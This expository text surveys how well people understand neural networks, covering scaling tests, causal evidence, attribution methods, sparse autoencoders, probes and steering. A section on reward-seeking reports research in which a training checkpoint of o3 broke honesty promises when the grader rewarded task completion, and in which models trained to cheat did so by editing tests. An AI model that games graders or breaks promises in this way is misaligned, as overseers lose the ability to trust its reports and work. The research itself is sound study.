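The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test for cumulative scales in the 1940s. If a scale is perfectly cumulative, knowing how many levels someone has reached is enough to know which ones. School arithmetic comes close, because almost everyone who can do long division can also add. In the invented table below, 1 means a person has reached a level of understanding of the model they study, and 0 means they have not.

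| Person | Purpose | Components | Interactions | Formal description | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker who uses a chatbot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher who has labelled features in an image network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher who has traced a circuit in a language model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student who found a formula for the three-unit network by trying all four inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
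| Theorist who can predict the effects of different training without looking inside the model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer who knows everything about a tiny network and its training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The student and the theorist break the order, because each has skipped some levels. The student's row would fit if its 1 for formal description were a 0, and the theorist's would fit if its 1 for theory were a 0. Since the table has 6 × 5 = 30 entries, 2 of which violate the order, Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 2/30 ≈ 0.93. By convention, a coefficient of at least 0.90 counts as evidence for a cumulative scale.

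Another common way of counting violations leads to the opposite conclusion. It predicts that a person who has reached two levels has reached the lowest two, which for the student are purpose and components. The student actually knows the purpose and has a formal description, so two entries are wrong. Two are also wrong for the theorist. With 4 violations, the coefficient falls to 1 − 4/30 = 0.87.

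A coefficient can also be high just because almost everyone, or almost no one, reaches certain levels. Suppose someone knew only how many of the six people had reached each level, and always guessed the more common result. They would get 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 21 entries right and 9 wrong. The cumulative order gets 2 or 4 wrong, depending on how analysts count, so it removes 7 (78%) or 5 (56%) of those 9 mistakes. Analysts often ask for at least 60%.

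The table also doesn't support ranking formal description below theory, because swapping the two columns leaves the number of violations unchanged under both ways of counting. Finding out which comes first would require comparing people who have only one of the two, and the table contains one person with only formal description and one with only theory.

Anyone repeating this with real people would need to score each level separately, because if formal description were defined as requiring knowledge of the components, the student would fit the order automatically. Habit could also produce a high coefficient. If every researcher began by studying components, the scale would look cumulative even if researchers could reach a formal description another way. A high coefficient is therefore not enough to show that one level is necessary for another, though a single well-checked exception would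 show that it isn't.

### Pearl's causal ladder

Another approach grades claims about models by the evidence for them. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, covers whether two things vary together. The middle rung, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes one of them. The top rung, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

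Unit B in the three-unit network illustrates all three. The output is always 0 when B is active and is 1 for two of the three inputs that leave B inactive, so B's activity is associated with the output. Holding B at 0 is an intervention, and it raises the average output over the four inputs from 1/2 to 3/4. A counterfactual claim concerns a single input, such as the claim that the output on 1, 1 would have been 1 if B had been inactive. The averages don't show this because they don't identify the input on which the output changed.

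Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models that refuse harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they can conclude that the change has this effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

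The order of Pearl's ladder is better justified than that of the transparency hierarchies, because evidence from one rung generally can't settle questions on the next. No number of barometer readings, for example, can show whether pushing the needle down would change the weather. Counterfactual questions, which form the top rung, are sometimes easier to answer in a neural network than elsewhere. A researcher can run the same input again with one component switched off, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims that a circuit is necessary, or is the only one, are much harder to check because other routes through the network may produce the same behaviour.

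### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues used the ladder to compare the language of interpretability papers with their evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two ratings, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. If the wording was on a higher rung than the method, they recorded a gap. Their codebook assigned methods and words to rungs, with examples such as these:

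| Rung | Method | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a simple classifier to read a property from activations | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| Intervention | Removing a part, or replacing its activity with activity from another input | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Testing whether a part is necessary | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, annotated the claims under human oversight, using the codebook and five worked examples. Joshi and colleagues also had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. Of the 185 scored claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. Overall, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, which suggests that lack of space did not cause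 the gaps.

To check the ratings, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, reclassify all the claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. The models reached 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording. Depending on the model, 34% to 66% of claims were classified as having a gap. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% of claims when it used a fixed prompt, without the repeated refinement of the original annotation. Even strong agreement would not have shown that the classifications were correct, since the models probably learned from many of the same papers.

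The result also depends on how the common verb "encodes" is classified. The codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung. If a paper used a simple classifier to show that a model "encodes" something, the gap would be two rungs under the codebook and zero under the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on such choices. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the proportion with a gap fell to 47%. They also say that their figures are not evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy, and mention a very strongly worded paper whose results several groups had replicated. The pilot gives good reason to think that claims are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports, but its estimate of how often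 is much less reliable.

### Auditing claims

Even evidence on the right rung can fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and an observer can tell them apart only by bringing a magnet near. Evidence identifies an explanation only if it rules out the other explanations, and whether it does usually depends on assumptions. For example, when researchers replace a component's activity and the output changes, they may assume that the replacement did not activate a normally unused route through the network.

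Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper titled *Position*, looked for such assumptions in ten interpretability papers. None had a section on them, although six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim required, and another three partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the numbers are not estimates for the whole field.

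Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. This adds little evidence, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, and such a section would normally be in the main text. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the abstracts used a measure in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

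Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want a public platform where researchers would continuously review claims and develop standards for checking them. One precedent they cite is GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence for a treatment. They describe an audit of an imaginary study whose researchers say they have found the model components that flag possible heart attacks in patient descriptions. The researchers measure success by the probability that the model gives to the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, but when they compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", they find that some of the components make no difference to the choice between them.

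For example, suppose that restoring a component's activity raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3, while other outputs become less likely. The two labels remain equally likely, so the component has not helped the model choose between them, although it would appear to help if auditors looked only at "urgent".

Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades, from A to E, for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. Their proposed system would combine evidence, such as how much removing each connection lowers performance, into a minimality score between 0 and 1 and compare it with thresholds such as 0.95 and 0.90. In a simpler demonstration, they had a language model check a toy explanation of a circuit for ten kinds of evidence. The explanation passed eight checks. It failed the other two because it did not show that the result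 held across different random starting points or explore what would happen if researchers broke ties differently when deciding which parts to remove.

The demonstration tests whether an explanation includes the right kinds of evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they have not yet tested the platform with users. A grade for minimality also wouldn't measure how much of the model someone understands. A thoroughly tested claim about one component could deserve a higher grade for evidence than a speculative theory of why training produced it, even though theory is the highest of the five levels. Anyone who reports a level of understanding should therefore report the strength of the evidence separately.

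## The first level: purpose, inputs and observed behaviour

First-level claims are usually the easiest to check because nobody has to look inside the model. They can cover the model's purpose, inputs and past behaviour, as well as its training data and objective (the score that training is designed to improve). Tests show the model's outputs only for the inputs people have tried, so nobody can directly observe the whole learned function, meaning the output the model would give for every possible input.

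The purpose, the objective and the learned function can all differ. Suppose the network's purpose is to predict which applicants will repay, but the bank trained it to reproduce loan officers' past decisions. The objective then rewards agreement with the officers even when they were wrong. The learned function depends on debts and postcode, which neither the purpose nor the objective specifies.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two real cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. A network for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both models looked correct on the kind of data used in training.

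### What developers disclose

Outsiders often know little about how a company built its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information about the company or its flagship model. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Of the 34 indicators on data, computing power, training methods and other resources, the average company satisfied 9.2. Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic satisfied at most three each. Companies did better on the 36 indicators about how people use the models, averaging 17.8. Some of these cover the uses and behaviours that a company permits or forbids, so readers can probably learn more about what a company wants its model to do than about the data used to train it.

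The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall partly reflects changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and fewer companies prepared their own reports. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Developers can release a model's weights without fully describing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Researchers can still study the components of these models, so they can make progress at the second level despite large gaps in their knowledge at the first.

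### Equal scores, different models

Full disclosure would not be enough to determine what a model has learned either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

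The simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

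D'Amour's team found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on distorted ones. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions.

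Language models varied in a similar way. The team made 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and the versions' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then measured how much more similar each version rated a sentence about a profession to one about a woman than to one about a man. Across the versions, the correlation between this difference and the proportion of women in the profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than others, even though they all matched people's ratings about equally well.

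Underspecification is different from a misleading pattern in the training data. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and one network that diagnosed skin lesions relied heavily on the ink. Someone who knew about the ink could have predicted that any network trained on those pictures would tend to have the same fault. But nobody could have predicted from the training data which of the 50 image networks would perform best on pixelated images, because they were all trained on the same data.

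### An experiment on reward-seeking

Some differences between models don't show up in ordinary tests. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, and another to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, their outputs could be identical. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

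To measure it, they changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers a second style. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If, for example, 80% of the first copy's answers and 30% of the second copy's used the first style, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

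The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models trained to please a different party also adopted it, because they inferred that their own party shared it. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise this as a test and respond accordingly.

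They checked the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's weak training, and notes that the original model already favoured the grader.

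They then studied four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In one condition, the documents stated that the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they stated the reverse.

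| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also distinguished two models from versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

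The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents. But biased documents probably don't explain why the gap grew, since the early and late checkpoints received the same ones.

This experiment only partly fits the first level. Training on the documents is an intervention because it changes the model's weights, but the researchers did not need to identify any component. They learned something about why the model behaved as it did by changing the whole model and observing its outputs.

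### How much each input matters

People can also study a model by asking how much each input contributed to an output. One common measure is the Shapley value, which comes from a method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It compares the actual inputs with a baseline, such as the inputs of an average applicant. Starting from the baseline, one switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two inputs, the value for the first is

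φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v(1) is the output with only input 1 at its actual value, v(∅) is the output with both at the baseline, and so on.

Suppose the bank's network scores an average applicant at 50 and a second applicant, who differs only in debts and postcode, at 90. Changing only the average applicant's debts to match the second applicant's raises the score to 70, and changing only the postcode raises it to 60.

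| Order | Change from debts | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 70 − 50 = 20 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| Postcode first | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

The Shapley values add up to 40, the difference between the two scores. A model with forty inputs would have about a trillion combinations to test, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them.

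An input can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. In the three-unit network, take 1, 1 as the input and 0, 0 as the baseline. Switching either input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and then switching the other brings it back to 0. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

### Checking saliency maps

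For image networks, researchers often display the importance of each pixel as a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working backwards. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

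Maps based on the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained model.

Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. Its results depended on how Adebayo's team compared the maps. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as an explanation of the network, even though the network's training had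 been largely erased.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A map could change whenever the weights do and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the tests as a minimum standard. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer kind of image network.

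### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

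Completeness can cause problems even when a model has only one input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 10. Model A outputs half its input, so its output is 0 at the baseline and 5 at the actual input. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 8 when the input is 4 and then falls by half a point per unit, reaching 5 when the input is 10. Completeness gives the input an attribution of 5 in both models. Yet raising the input to 11 would increase A's output to 5.5 and reduce B's to 4.5. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising the input will increase or reduce the output.

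The theorem covers any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from an attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, so it already reaches this limit.

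The theorem also assumes that the input in question can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must include ones that behave either way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions will mislead users about every network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attribution methods on trained networks, using eight datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method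 did much better than chance on images.

Shapley values remain a valid way to divide the difference from a baseline. All the methods also recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients reliably describe the effects of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, people can run the model on many altered inputs. In an example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to them more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided we know a limit on how quickly the output can change.

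Correlated inputs are also difficult to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank trained two equally accurate networks, one relying on income and the other on postcode. A faithful ranking would differ between the two networks, so a stable ranking would be wrong about at least one of them. This is another case of underspecification, and an accurate ranking for one network may not hold after the bank retrains it.

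### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A person passes the test for this level if they can predict a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those already tried. D'Amour et al. describe three kinds of stress test that could supply such inputs. Testers can look at particular groups within a dataset, take data from a new source, or change one thing about an input and see whether the output changes. They should ask the person for predictions before running these tests, then compare them with the predictions of a simple rule, such as assuming that the model will do as well as before.

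For the pixelated images, that rule would predict a score of 75.9%, but the average was 19.7%. Someone who had tested a few dozen of the networks could predict about 20% for the next one and usually be within 5 points. Such a prediction requires no knowledge of the network's internal workings, but it covers only the overall score. Predicting individual answers would be much harder, because these networks often disagree with one another.

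A change of equipment can make old test results unreliable. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in diabetics, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between the networks on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on ordinary test pictures. A hospital that buys a new camera would therefore need to test its network again, or know which aspects of a picture the network responds to.

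In these tests, as in simulatability experiments, a wrong prediction may reflect a lack of skill, and a modest number of tests may miss behaviour that occurs only once in a million inputs. Testers must also know which inputs are new to the model. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. So an outsider who correctly predicts that a model will solve a supposedly new problem can't rule out that the solution was in its training data.

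## The second level: what the components represent

Someone understands what a component represents when they have a label that predicts when it will be active and what will change if someone alters it. In the three-unit network, the label "both inputs are 1" predicts that unit B will be active only on the input 1, 1, and that holding B at 0 will change the output on that input and no other. Suppose someone adds a unit C, which copies B's activity but has no connection to the output. The same label predicts C's activity perfectly, but removing C does not change the output because the network never uses the information C carries.

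The prediction about effects can be rough at this level. Someone who labels part of a language model "baseball" should expect that raising its activity will make the model mention baseball. They don't need to know which other parts transmit the effect, since that belongs to the third level.

### Why single neurons often fail as units

The network's own units, or neurons, are the obvious parts to label, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests how well labels fit neurons in three models. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new texts activated the neuron (ten did). Random guessing would score 0.5. The average score over 100 randomly chosen neurons was 0.565 in one ordinary model, 0.605 in another, and 0.866 in a model that allowed only a few neurons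 to be active at once.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activations x of a layer with n neurons as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than n, and almost all of the a's are zero for any one input.

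For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative can represent three topics as evenly spaced directions: baseball at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and law at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes for all three topics and the second's changes for cooking and law, so no single topic is a good label for either neuron, even though each direction corresponds to one topic.

### How probes and sparse autoencoders find features

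To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, records the model's activations on texts with and without it, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the texts without the concept from the average of those with it. In the two-neuron example, baseball texts average (1, 0) and an equal mix of cooking and law texts averages (−0.5, 0), so the difference is w = (1.5, 0). Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of w and adding the results gives 1.5 for a baseball text and −0.75 for a cooking or law text. A linear probe instead learns w through training, which adjusts w until a score between 0 and 1, computed from the same sum, is as close as possible to 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it.

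According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to catalogue the information in language models. Probes have two weaknesses. A researcher must think of a concept before probing for it, and a probe would find the information in unit C as readily as in unit B.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of concepts. It is a small extra network that people train on the activations of the model they are studying, and it works as follows:

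1. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is called a latent.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the latents, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec, which is the autoencoder's guess at a feature.
3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises activity in the latents, so that only a few are active at once.
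4. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each latent and writes a label.

In the two-neuron example, an encoder could multiply x by each of the three topic directions. A baseball text would give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU would turn into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder would return the original (1, 0). A text about both baseball and cooking would have x = (0.5, 0.87) and latents of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The encoder would identify the right topics but at half their strength, so the method works best when few features are active together.

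Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained ones with 73,728 latents for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They also tested whether autoencoders recover the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

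When all the directions were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered 3 out of 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. Real features are probably harder to recover than these artificial ones, which were independent of one another. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including latents that never activate, duplicates, and sets of features that change when training starts from different random numbers.

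### Scoring labels by how well they predict activity

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of labels by hand, so they usually have language models write and test them. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini saw up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and wrote a short description. A separate copy then read the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The label's score is the proportion of correct guesses,

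score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of texts, yₘ records whether text m activated the latent, and ŷₘ is the guess. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because half of the test texts activate the latent, and real text is rarely so balanced. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 1,000, and its label gives the right answer for 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. In 1,000 texts, the label would have a 90% chance of flagging the active one and would wrongly flag about 100 others, so fewer than 1% of its positive predictions would be right.

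A label can also fit a component's strongest examples but not the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only randomly chosen pieces of text. Autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives in that test, so their advantage did not come only from their strongest examples.

### Testing labels on people

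A language model may be able to use a description that means little to a person, so *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested people on features from six vision transformers, which are image networks built on the same design as language models. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large image collections, in some cases with captions. After quality checks, the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

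The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features, and chose those that mattered most when each model classified a fixed set of 559 images. Participants studied an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Each participant then did one of two tasks.

In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 0.5 on a spot with average activity and 1 on the most active spot. For example, if 70% of the pixels were less active than average, a click on a spot more active than 85% of all pixels would score 0.75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

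In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team measured how well each description matched the most active parts of the photographs (plausibility) and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. They scored plausibility with CLIP, a network that compares images with text and was also one of the six models under test. Six alternative scoring networks gave similar results.

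| Model | Training | Location score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

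All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a model of similar size, on location, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, and it means researchers can't assume they understand a feature because it seems clear to them.

Better performance did not bring more interpretable features in the six models that Colin and colleagues tested. They conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because no interpretability score correlated significantly with performance on three vision tasks. But with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for image classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing an image into regions, so more capable models may well be harder to interpret. The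 concentration of a feature's activity within an image predicted interpretability better than performance did, and its correlation with the location score was 0.91.

The team also found a flaw in an older test. In that test, people saw images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. They could often choose correctly by ruling out the wrong image. When the team replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants had originally scored 83% on the first network and 80% on the second, but the gain over these baselines was larger for the second.

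The newer location task depends on heatmaps that only estimate where a feature is active. Using a second method to make the heatmaps did not change the broad ranking of the models. Neither task tests whether the feature affects the model's output.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of component knowledge on the same concepts. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features at each of four places in two Gemma models, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. In the detection test, a method had to tell these texts apart. The method's score is the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

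In the steering test, the researchers altered the model's activations to bring the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The researchers also compared these methods with asking for the concept in the prompt and with LoRA, which retrains the model by adding a small number of weights.

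| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering. A direction can therefore predict very well whether a concept is present but have little useful effect on the output. Word counts did almost as well at detection without using the model's activations, so success at detection is weak evidence about what the model represents.

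The autoencoders scored poorly partly because of their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had a latent that tracked the concept, but a different latent had that label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing latents by example slightly lowered the steering score, however, from 0.165 to 0.157.

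In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend autoencoders by labelling features differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions, and looked for features that were active on most posts with a tag and few without it. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. With labels from several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions.

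This shows that some autoencoder features have labels that predict their effects, but not that most do. Jørgensen and Hansen could discard features that matched no tag, while the methods in AxBench had to handle every listed concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for checking labels than for running products. A label that fits only one collection of texts may fail when someone increases the feature's activation and reads what the model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) examines whether label scores could replace this check. Jørgensen and Hansen report that it found some correlation between a feature's score and its usefulness for steering.

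### What random networks and random features score

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. With a threshold of 5%, for example, 1,000 comparisons of pure noise would give about 50 false positives.

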